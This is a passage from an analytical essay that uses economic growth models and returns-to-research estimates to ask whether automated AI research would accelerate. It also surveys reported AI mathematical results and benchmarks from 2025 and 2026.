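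The idea production function shows what this feedback would do:

dA/dt = L^λ · A^(1−β)

Suppose that AI systems do all the research. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* follows recent economic models and sets their labour, L, equal to the available computing power, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, A. If efficiency doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research. Replacing L with C · A gives

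dA/dt = C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If computing power stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A only when λ is greater than β. When the two are equal, growth is exponential. When λ is smaller, each improvement raises the difficulty of the next one by more than it raises research output, so growth slows, and each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

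For any positive β, the condition for acceleration is the same as

r = λ/β > 1

Here r is the returns ratio, the number of times research output doubles when cumulative research input doubles. To see why it equals λ/β, suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate n. Knowledge then settles at a growth rate of λn/β, as shown earlier, while the total of all past effort settles at a growth rate of n. By the time that total has doubled once, knowledge has doubled λ/β times. (*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the letter r for the exponent 1+λ−β instead, which is greater than 1 under the same condition.)

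We can therefore estimate r by dividing the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of research effort, as long as both were steady and institutions did not change. We don't need to know how much of the research was duplicated. For chips, 35 per cent divided by 6.8 per cent gives about 5.

### One formula and two forecasts

The table applies the formula to two estimates of β from Bloom and colleagues, with λ set to 1. It assumes the first doubling takes ten years in both cases.

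| | Transistors per chip | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.2 | about 3 |
| r | 5 | about one-third |
| Years for successive doublings | 10, 5.7, 3.3, 1.9 | 10, 40, 160, 640 |
| Rise in effort per doubling needed to keep pace | 15% | eightfold |

In both chips and the wider economy, effort rose and research productivity fell, which is the pattern Chollet and Thorstad rely on. Yet if effort grew in proportion to the technology, chip progress would accelerate and progress in the wider economy would slow down. Moore's Law, which Thorstad presents as a prime example of diminishing returns, is well above the threshold for acceleration. So we can't tell from falling research productivity alone whether automated research would accelerate.

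The last row shows how strong the feedback would have to be to keep the growth rate from falling. Research effort would have to rise by at least 15 per cent each time the number of transistors on a chip doubled. In the economy as a whole, it would have to rise to eight times its previous level each time technology doubled. Kremer's model of the distant past, in the version described earlier, had feedback of about this strength. A 1 per cent improvement in technology supported 3 per cent more people, so a doubling supported eight times as many. For a long period of human history, then, results did create more potential researchers and growth accelerated, and Chollet's third step describes only the period after that feedback had weakened.

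The forecast for chips leaves out the time needed to put each improvement to use. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined computers that do all the research needed to double their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, speed becomes infinite after four years. Adding the difficulty of chip research, with β at 0.2, delays this only to about 4.7 years. But the later doublings would each take less than a day, which is too short to design, build and equip a factory for the new chips.

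*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time needed to go once around the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. Suppose each round takes a year and squares an AI's ability, which starts at 2. Its ability would be 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. This is much faster than exponential growth, yet ability is still finite in every year. A minimum generation time rules out reaching infinity in a finite time, but not an extremely fast rise. Delayed neutrons similarly slowed the growth of the reaction in Fermi's reactor without stopping it, so the reaction took minutes to double.

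The formula also measures efficiency, or how much research a given set of computers can do, rather than intelligence. More efficient software produces more AI researchers of the same ability. Progress could be faster than the formula implies if AI could also make the researchers more capable, as Yudkowsky expects, or slower if the extra researchers have to wait for experiments, as Kelly expects.

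Neither β in the table comes from AI research, and estimates for AI conflict. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* argues that the feedback would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

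### Which versions survive

Past progress shows that feedback alone does not guarantee an explosion. Scientists have used their discoveries to make better research tools for centuries, yet American productivity growth has not accelerated since 1947. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, and so is any forecast that simply extends Kurzweil's curves. Crivello's argument about copying is still a reason why AI research might differ from human research, but his graphs of past growth add little support.

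If β in AI research is as high as it seems to be in the wider economy, self-improvement would slow down even with full automation, as Chollet concludes. But his stronger claim, that a self-improving system cannot explode, does not follow from the record, because β has been far lower for at least one important technology.

Thorstad is also still right to ask for better evidence, although acceleration is less extraordinary than he suggests, since growth sped up greatly with farming and again with industry. But the claim that intelligence could rise a thousandfold within months or a few years is extraordinary.

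He is also right that r would have to stay above 1 throughout such a rise, since an acceleration could end once the easy improvements ran out. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings. The number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times between 1971 and 2014 with an average β of only 0.2, so difficulty can rise slowly over a very large improvement. But engineers could count transistors and knew that smaller ones would be useful. We don't know whether AI researchers can find a similarly long series of improvements to intelligence.

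## Results produced by AI systems in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, researchers with much the same kind of brain made every discovery in the record. AI systems have begun to produce new mathematics, and companies replace these systems with more capable ones within months. Most of the results date from 2026, and mathematicians are still checking many of them, but the results give early evidence of what happens when the researchers themselves improve.

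Reported results from AI systems increased quickly in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but, as far as he knew, had not made a single discovery. METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, quotes him in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, a note from August 2026. A single solved problem was still news in late 2025, when The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* covered a report by the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt that had not yet been peer reviewed. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems.

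### Tests on fixed lists of open problems

AI Impacts could estimate how long conjectures stay open only because its list included the unsolved ones, but announcements of AI results usually leave out failures. In a 2026 lecture, the mathematician Terence Tao complained that this omission prevents anyone from calculating a success rate. He also mentioned undisclosed costs, unknown amounts of human help, and solutions that may already exist in the literature.

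*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test designed to avoid these problems. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open in his Erdős catalogue. He looked for the most difficult and interesting ones, and included only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. An AI system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and no internet access or human guidance.

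A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. It disproved a conjecture about colouring infinite graphs, at a cost of $218, and proved one about the prime factors of sums, at a cost of $247. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved none.

Two out of 68 is a low score, but it is a high rate of discovery by historical standards. At the hazard rate of 0.6 per cent a year from the AI Impacts study, mathematicians would solve about 0.4 of these problems in a year and would have a 6 per cent chance of solving two or more. GPT-6 Astra needed about 15 hours per solution. The historical rate for these problems may well be below 0.6 per cent, because Bloom chose ones that looked hard to mathematicians, and most had received a lot of attention.

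The test also isolates differences in ability better than any historical series can. All five models had the same problems, tools and spending limit, so the difference in results must come from the models or from luck. GPT-6 Astra's successes are unlikely to be luck, because across the main test and some further attempts it solved one of the two problems six times out of six and the other four out of four.

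Those further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought its total to five solutions. One of the additional solutions disproved a 1931 conjecture that Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem. But Adamczewski and Bloom also ran 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems, and none succeeded. A new model seems to solve the problems it can fairly soon and then make little progress on the rest, much as a fixed group of mathematicians would solve the easy problems first. The two solutions in the main test cost about $10,000 each, including failed attempts. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or more than $44,000 per solution.

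Success rates are far higher on less prominent problems. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) tested models on 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. Claude Opus 4.8, with a budget of $50 per conjecture, solved 147, or 30 per cent. Claude Fable 5, with $200 per conjecture, solved 44 of a random subset of 100, although it solved none of Bloom's 68 problems.

Most of the encyclopedia's conjectures had probably received little attention. Nearly half of the 492 concern sequences whose entries list no links or references, and one mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37 per cent of the 492. Google's Gemini model had selected an initial 500 from a longer list, partly because they looked suitable for automated proof. A success rate on "open problems" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who chose the problems and why.

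Adamczewski also found that the share of conjectures solved rose by about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. If that trend continued, raising the share from 44 to 64 per cent would require spending a hundred times as much, $20,000 per conjecture instead of $200. AI systems, too, face diminishing returns on a fixed set of problems, at least until a better model is available.

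Two other tests fall between these extremes. In the second round of First Proof, mathematicians posed ten problems that they had solved but not published, and expert referees gave at least one of four AI systems a passing grade on seven of them. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (He, 2026) reports that, by autumn 2026, AI systems had solved five of the 49 FrontierMath open problems alone and people working with AI had solved another five. The ten solved problems included six of the 22 that experts graded as moderately interesting, two of the 18 solid results, one of the six major advances and one of the three breakthroughs. The numbers are small, but they show no clear tendency for important problems to be harder for AI.

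### Announced results, from May to October

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI system had found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture. Erdős conjectured that, among n points in the plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than n. The system found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs grows faster than this, by a fixed power of n. Alberto's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes the claim that this was the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics.

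Accounts differ on which model found the disproof. He credits GPT-5.4, while Jin, Ke and Sui (2026), in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, describe an unreleased OpenAI model. The result is the most secure of the major announcements. Adamczewski and Bloom treat the problem as solved and call the AI solutions to it and two other famous Erdős problems a watershed. The argument used methods from algebraic number theory that specialists in the problem did not normally use, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since improved it.

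The October release was much larger, and the reliability of its results varies. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 major open problems and published 722 papers on 372 of them. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent. The average result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

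Sources give different figures for how many of these results a computer has checked. Leech and colleagues say that 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean certificate, which would be about 156 of the 372 problems or 303 of the 722 papers. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026), published eight days later, says that about 300 results have passed formal verification. The two figures would agree if one counts problems and the other counts papers, but neither source confirms this, and other people may have formalised more results in the meantime.

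| What one counts in the October release | Number | Share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 722 | not comparable |
| Problems with any claimed progress | 372 | 9.3% |
| Problems with a claimed full solution | about 234 | 5.9% |
| Problems with a complete Lean certificate | probably about 156 | 3.9% |

A Lean certificate shows that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the problem mathematicians had in mind. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had done this for the whole set. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Leech wrote in November that the results range from work worthy of a Fields Medal to claims that are wrong.

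Some of the results also depend on one another. One paper claims that no algorithm can decide which polynomial equations have solutions in fractions, a question related to Hilbert's tenth problem. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had outside confirmation, and it fails if either is wrong. A better-supported paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros in a region where nobody had previously been able to rule them out. Outsiders have repeated the Lean check of that proof.

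### The November claims

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the zeros of this function, apart from a well-understood set, lie on one vertical line. In August 2026 a version of Claude raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, counting only what mathematicians call simple zeros. Anthropic said then that the model could not resolve the hypothesis itself. OpenAI's result about the region without zeros followed in October.

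On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a full proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had developed with an internal version of Claude. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he published only Lean code and no human-readable proof. The code ran to about 17 million lines. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the statement and the proof the next day. Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code matched the library's statement of the hypothesis, and separate programs had then checked the proof. The reported certificate covers the classical hypothesis, but Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version.

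This is strong evidence that the proof is correct, though mathematicians do not yet fully understand it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people have since cut the code to 300,000 lines, and to 76,000 in one version, and that some leading mathematicians are beginning to follow the argument. As of early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, the prize rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years.

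Alpöge chose the general approach, adapting a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting, so the result does not show what Claude could have done alone. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and says that it "far outpaced me" near the end.

Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of VP versus VNP, a conjecture posed by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant in 1979. It concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, but nobody has found one for the permanent. Valiant conjectured that no fast method exists, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications needed must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

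This result has been checked less completely. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supplied proofs in Lean and that Anthropic's passed three independent checking programs. It also reports finding no public record of a full review by mathematicians. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's documentation: "No human mathematician has checked the proof." On 3 December, Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described the result as a claim. A proof that VP ≠ VNP would not settle the better-known question of P versus NP.

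The two proofs appeared about six hours apart and differ in parts of their approach, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had posted results on fluid equations on the same day that OpenAI announced a related result. These cases resemble the multiple discoveries that Merton collected, and they suggest that rival systems can reach some of the same problems at about the same time. The results in each pair may not be fully independent, because one company may publish quickly after seeing the other's result, and Alpöge has said that OpenAI's earlier work convinced him the fluid problem was about to be solved. Each pair should count as one discovery in a total of AI solutions.

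### Comparing the October release with the historical rate

If each of 4,000 open problems has a 0.6 per cent chance of being solved in a year, mathematicians should solve about 24 a year. OpenAI claimed about 234 full solutions, roughly ten years' worth at the historical rate.

The answer depends heavily on the rate chosen. Hisano and Sornette's data gave a hazard of 1 per cent. The mathematician Ben Green keeps a list of about 100 open problems in his own areas. METR counts 13 dated solutions to these between 2019 and 2025, which gives a more recent estimate of about 2 per cent a year.

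| Comparison list | Yearly hazard | Expected solutions a year from 4,000 | Years to reach 234 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjectures in the AI Impacts study | 0.6% | 24 | 10 |
| Hisano and Sornette's conjectures | 1% | 40 | 6 |
| Green's problems, 2019–2025 | 2% | 80 | 3 |

For mathematicians to solve 234 of the problems in one year, the hazard would have to be about 6 per cent, well above any of these estimates.

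But many of the conjectures behind the 0.6 per cent figure are famous because they resisted solution, whereas OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems must include many lesser-known ones. Mathematicians would have solved more than 24 of the 4,000 in a year if some of these problems are easier, but they might have solved fewer if almost nobody was working on others. We can't tell from the release which effect is larger.

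A narrower comparison reduces this problem. Leech and colleagues say that the apparent proofs include 90 from a list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. At a rate of 0.6 per cent a year, about three of the 500 would be solved annually, so 90 would represent about thirty years of work. However, AI systems compiled the ranking, and mathematicians might choose differently.

The standards of proof also differ. Most solutions in the historical lists have survived years of scrutiny, while many of OpenAI's have not. If we count only the roughly 156 problems that probably have Lean certificates, the release represents two to seven years of solutions, depending on the hazard. Some of those certificates may cover only special cases, which would lower the figure further.

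The two numbers also measure different things. A hazard rate describes an ongoing flow of solutions, whereas the October release reports what a new system solved from a large stock of open problems. Most of the 234 solutions may have been within the system's reach from the start, and the same model might add far fewer in a second pass, as GPT-6 Astra did on Bloom's list. The release is therefore good evidence that the discovery rate in mathematics jumped in 2026, but it doesn't show whether the rate will keep rising. To find out, one could give each new model the problems its predecessors failed to solve, with the same budget, and see whether the share solved grows.

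### Attempts to measure the overall rate

METR looked for a change around January 2026 in the total number of discoveries, whether or not people credited AI. This avoids judging how much AI contributed to each result. METR used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and warns that mistakes probably remain.

The clearest change was in the number of software vulnerabilities disclosed, which are flaws that an attacker could exploit. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. The number for the Firefox browser rose from 210 to 342 over the same periods. Microsoft was disclosing vulnerabilities at about 2.5 times its 2025 rate.

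A rise in the number of known vulnerabilities may not mean a proportionate rise in danger or in important discoveries. METR cites figures from the security company VulnCheck showing that, in the first half of 2026, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45 per cent over the previous six months, but the number that attackers had exploited grew by only 10 per cent. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so the gap may later narrow. People have also spent heavily on this kind of search. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million of access to one of its models for finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

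In mathematics, METR found a probable acceleration that was harder to measure. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from long-standing lists, including the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's 1998 list. Solutions to Erdős problems had also become more frequent, but the increase began in 2024, before AI systems could plausibly explain much of it, and METR dated many of the solutions by a rough method that Bloom warns against. METR's note predates the October and November results, so the acceleration in mathematics would probably look sharper now.

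METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation, where researchers try to make a known procedure faster or more efficient. The chess program Stockfish kept gaining about 50 Elo points a year. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had contributed five improvements, but these made up a fairly small part of the total progress. This puzzled METR, because researchers had reported that AI could beat the best known results on particular optimisation problems. Companies may be keeping their best improvements secret.

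One of METR's series may already have changed. The fastest known method of multiplying large tables of numbers takes a number of steps proportional to their width raised to some power. Researchers had lowered the best proven exponent by 0.0024 since 2010, to about 2.371. In November, according to Root.cz, OpenAI claimed that the exact value is 2.25. If the proof holds, this reduction is about fifty times larger than all the improvements since 2010 combined. The result would still be theoretical, and its practical use would depend on how well people can implement it on real computers.

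Jin and colleagues had an AI model read all 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and 20 August 2026 on a site where researchers share their work before publication. The share of papers whose authors said that AI had made a substantive mathematical contribution rose from 1.39 per cent in March to 14.09 per cent in August. Part of this increase may come from authors becoming more willing to disclose their use of AI. Any undisclosed use would make the true share higher than the reported share in every month.

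These papers contained 717 records of named open problems. The AI model labelled 510 as fully resolved, 93 as partly resolved and 103 as still open, and could not classify the other 11. The labels are based on what the papers claim about their own results, and neither the model nor the researchers checked the proofs.

### What the totals leave out

Counts of AI results can mislead in the same ways as counts of papers and inventions. Monthly submissions in combinatorics roughly doubled from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but METR does not treat this as a doubling of discovery. AI has made it easier to write papers as well as to prove theorems.

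The number of problems solved also depends on what counts as one solution. Adamczewski and Bloom examine an earlier project in which an AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and resolved nine. Some of the statements were parts or variants of the same problem, so the nine covered only seven problems, of which the agent had unambiguously solved four. A solution can also be counted twice if the problem is on more than one list. For example, problem 44 on Green's list is also number 1202 on the Erdős list.

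These differences can be large. Left to Solve counts 2,616 claimed solutions, about eleven times the number of full solutions that OpenAI claimed in October. If four in nine of the 2,616 claims survived a check like the one above, about 1,160 would remain, but this is only an illustration because the proportion comes from a single small project. Before comparing such a total with the historical record, someone would have to merge duplicates, separate special cases from full solutions, and remove claims that were wrong or already known. We would also need to know how many problems people had attempted.

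### Empirical and open-ended research

Mathematics suits these systems partly because a computer can check the answer. METR notes that most scientific work has no single measure of success, and that in the fields that do have one, results are usually easy to check. Physicists, chemists and biologists depend on their colleagues' judgement and, eventually, on experiments. Defector mentions that an OpenAI researcher tried to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed after using 400 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. If the attempt had produced a consistent theory, physicists would still have needed observations to decide whether it described the world.

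Even within mathematics, the tests cover only part of what researchers do, because they begin with a precise question that a person has already asked. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, says that finding the right statement is often much harder than proving it. Yang-Hui He says that AI has not yet raised a major conjecture that meets a standard he helped to propose. The standard requires that the conjecture come from the AI without human steering, be clear enough to state, and be interesting and difficult enough for mathematicians to work on.

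## How research by machines differs from the human record

A society that wanted more researchers had to raise and teach them. An AI company can instead run more copies of a model it has already trained, and its next model may also be more capable. Both changes could make discovery accelerate more than one would expect from the human record. But research also needs experiments, data, reliable checks and good questions, which extra AI systems don't automatically provide.

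### Copies, speed and shared knowledge

Training a leading AI model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained a model can then run a great many copies. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that these computers could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of the models of that time, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years. They also estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people did research on AI software, and that the vast majority of them were not working on the most advanced systems.

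The number of copies of an AI system is a poor measure of research effort if each copy thinks inefficiently. Eth and Davidson consider a system that needs thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one. Ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Better software could later reduce the time each copy needs, but nobody can speed up human thinking in the same way.

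In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe moving fluids. The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026) reports that thousands of AI agents worked in parallel for 88 hours. If there were 2,000 of them, they put in as many hours as one person working full time for 88 years. Truthout's opinion article *AI Company Leaders Capitalize on Fear to Lobby for Regulations That Suit Them* (2026) puts the cost of the computing at $15–20 million. A company with enough money can assemble this much effort in days.

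Copies of one model may also duplicate one another's work more than human researchers do, because they have the same knowledge and the same blind spots. The repeated failures on most of Bloom's 68 Erdős conjectures are consistent with this. If so, λ is low for their research.

Copying also reduces the burden of knowledge, because a company trains a model once, over several months, and every copy starts with what the model learned. This favours faster progress, especially on questions that draw on several fields. However, when one copy discovers something, the others don't learn it automatically. They have to read about it, or the company has to train the next model on it.

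Forecasts based on the number of researchers also leave out improvements in ability. They will be too low if more capable models can solve problems that earlier models could not, however many copies were run.

### The parts of a project that stay slow

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks applies to any project with a part that can't be sped up, such as waiting for an experiment. If that part takes 20 per cent of the time, the whole project can become at most five times faster. More generally,

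overall speed-up = 1 / [s + (1 − s)/k]

where s is the share of the original time that can't be sped up, and k is how many times faster the rest becomes.

| Speed-up of the rest | 20% stays slow | 10% stays slow | 5% stays slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 | 5.3 | 6.9 |
| 100-fold | 4.8 | 9.2 | 16.8 |
| Unlimited | 5 | 10 | 20 |

If automation makes 80 per cent of research work ten times faster and leaves the other 20 per cent unchanged, research as a whole becomes 3.6 times faster. Making the automated work a hundred times faster raises the overall gain only to 4.8, and no further speed-up of that work can raise it above 5. Each time researchers halve the share of work that is not sped up, this limit doubles. The gains from automation can therefore stay modest for years and then grow quickly as the last tasks are automated, so small gains today are weak evidence that later ones will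 be small.

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) estimates that AI brings a productivity gain of about 50 per cent in mathematics, although it can often do in minutes what used to take hours. At that rate, the same work still takes two-thirds of the original time. The remaining work includes thinking of theorems worth proving, reorganising the argument and understanding the result. The estimate is one person's guess, and dynomight reports still following much the same routine as before AI. People who reorganise their work around AI may gain more.

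AI research has bottlenecks of its own. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose total computation is the sum of two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two use the same amount at first, perfecting one can only halve the total. Some improvements are also limited in size. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Such limits would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

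Training data might be another limit. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, such as better filtering of the text models learn from. Filtering may bring only a one-time gain, but AI systems could help design new training tasks. Anson Ho and colleagues argue instead that most progress in algorithms has made each piece of data more useful, which would make a shortage of data less likely.

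### Estimates of returns in software research

If AI systems did all the research on AI software, progress would accelerate for as long as the returns ratio r stayed above 1.

Eth and Davidson rely largely on estimates that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho made for the research group Epoch in 2024. The estimates compare growth in a program's efficiency with growth in research effort, with effort in image recognition measured by the number of researchers in the field.

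| Kind of software | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed limits) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Satisfiability solvers (testing whether logical conditions can all hold) | 3.5 |

Four of the five estimates are above 1, but they are uncertain. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson consider the most relevant, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4, so the data are compatible with acceleration or slowing. The average researcher may also have become better or worse as the field grew. The image-recognition figure measures how little compute people needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run them.

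Eth and Davidson also make a rougher estimate for algorithms in general. Efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28 per cent a year, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 per cent a year, which gives an r of 4. They caution against putting much weight on this estimate because few programmers try to invent better algorithms.

They then use judgement to adjust the figures for AI. Improvements made after a model's main training could raise r by up to a factor of two, and so could new abilities that efficiency doesn't measure. Their best guess is therefore 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 if AI developers have a fixed amount of computing power, because past researchers had more every year.

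The range of 0.5 to 2 allows almost any outcome. In the table, the first doubling takes one month, which is Forethought's assumption for the time just after full automation, and r stays constant.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Total improvement after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | at least 8-fold |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | at least 32-fold |
| 1 | the same | about 4,000-fold |
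| 2 | 0.71 times | infinite after 3.4 months |

The last row can't literally happen, because computers have physical limits and r must fall as software approaches them. The first two rows matter as much, because they show that a year of progress could be fast and disruptive even when an r below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration. Software could improve more than thirtyfold in a year even if progress slowed from the start. Eth and Davidson compare this, very roughly, with the yearly progress of leading AI systems in 2025, which also depended on more and better chips.

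### Whether computing power is a bottleneck

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. By one estimate, 90 per cent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments rather than final training runs. If companies had millions of automated researchers but no more chips, many of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

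Counting computing power as a research input affects the estimates of r as well as the forecast. Suppose that software efficiency grows by 28 per cent a year and the number of researchers by 20 per cent. Counting only researchers gives an r of 1.4. If half of research spending goes on computing power, which grows by 40 per cent a year, research effort grows by an average of 30 per cent and r falls to 0.93. Software efficiency grows at the same rate in both calculations, but in the second, the computers' contribution is no longer attributed to the researchers.

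The benefit of adding researchers depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. If each experiment needs a fixed amount of both thought and computing power, a hundred times as many researchers with the same chips would do no more research. If thought and computing power can partly replace each other and contribute equally, they would do ten times as much. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how easily one replaces the other in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

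Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could work around a shortage of computing power. With more efficient software, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. They can catch mistakes before an experiment begins and stop it once the result is clear.

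These replies make a complete halt unlikely, but small experiments may not reveal which ideas work on a large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements in AI algorithms had helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show why this matters:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the software, T is the computing power used for training, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more chips. But expecting more chips each year may be the only reason developers found methods suited to large models. With a fixed supply of chips, they might look for different methods.

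Training time is another constraint. If every new model needed three months of training, there could be only four generations a year. Developers could shorten training by giving up some improvement in ability. With a thirtyfold gain in training efficiency, they could train a model in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain for improving it. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it.

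An experiment could settle part of the dispute. A company could randomly give some research teams more labour and others more computing power, then compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment and a cheaper survey asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

The supply of chips can grow. Global computing capacity has increased about 3.3-fold a year, and AI companies can use revenue and investment to buy more chips. But local opposition can stop construction, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

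### The productivity gain per capability point

Most estimates of r concern a future in which AI does all the research. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues asked whether AI already helped its developers enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Self-sustaining acceleration requires

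r × (gain in research effort per point) × (points per unit of software progress) > 1

Their estimates for the three terms come from different kinds of evidence:

- **Return to research.** Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. So did the staff of leading AI companies and the computing power available for experiments. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of about 1.
- **Points per unit of software progress.** Among past models, 2.7 times as much computing power (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale) went with about 6.5 more points. If better software has the same effect as more computing power, doubling its efficiency adds about 4.5 points.
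- **Gain in research effort per point.** There is almost no direct evidence for this term, so they calculated how large it would have to be.

The required gain is 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. When r is 1, research effort must double with each doubling of software efficiency to keep the growth rate steady. Doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, and 4.5 successive gains of about 15 per cent compound to roughly a doubling.

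To compare this with experience, Cunningham and colleagues started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. Studies at that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher, and by then Anthropic's engineers had reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded.

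At 9 per cent per point, doubling software efficiency raises research effort by only about half, so progress would slow without more people or chips. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

The true gain is probably smaller than 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues consider the engineers' fourfold estimate very likely too high, and a faster engineer doesn't speed up the experiments. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the fourfold gain doesn't quite match the 16 points. In a wider METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point, about four to seven times too weak. That range overlaps with Naam's estimate that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger.

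The threshold is uncertain too, because researchers disagree about how fast software improves. The table shows the same calculation with other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in software efficiency | r | Gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold (leading models) | 0.83 | 18% |
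| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
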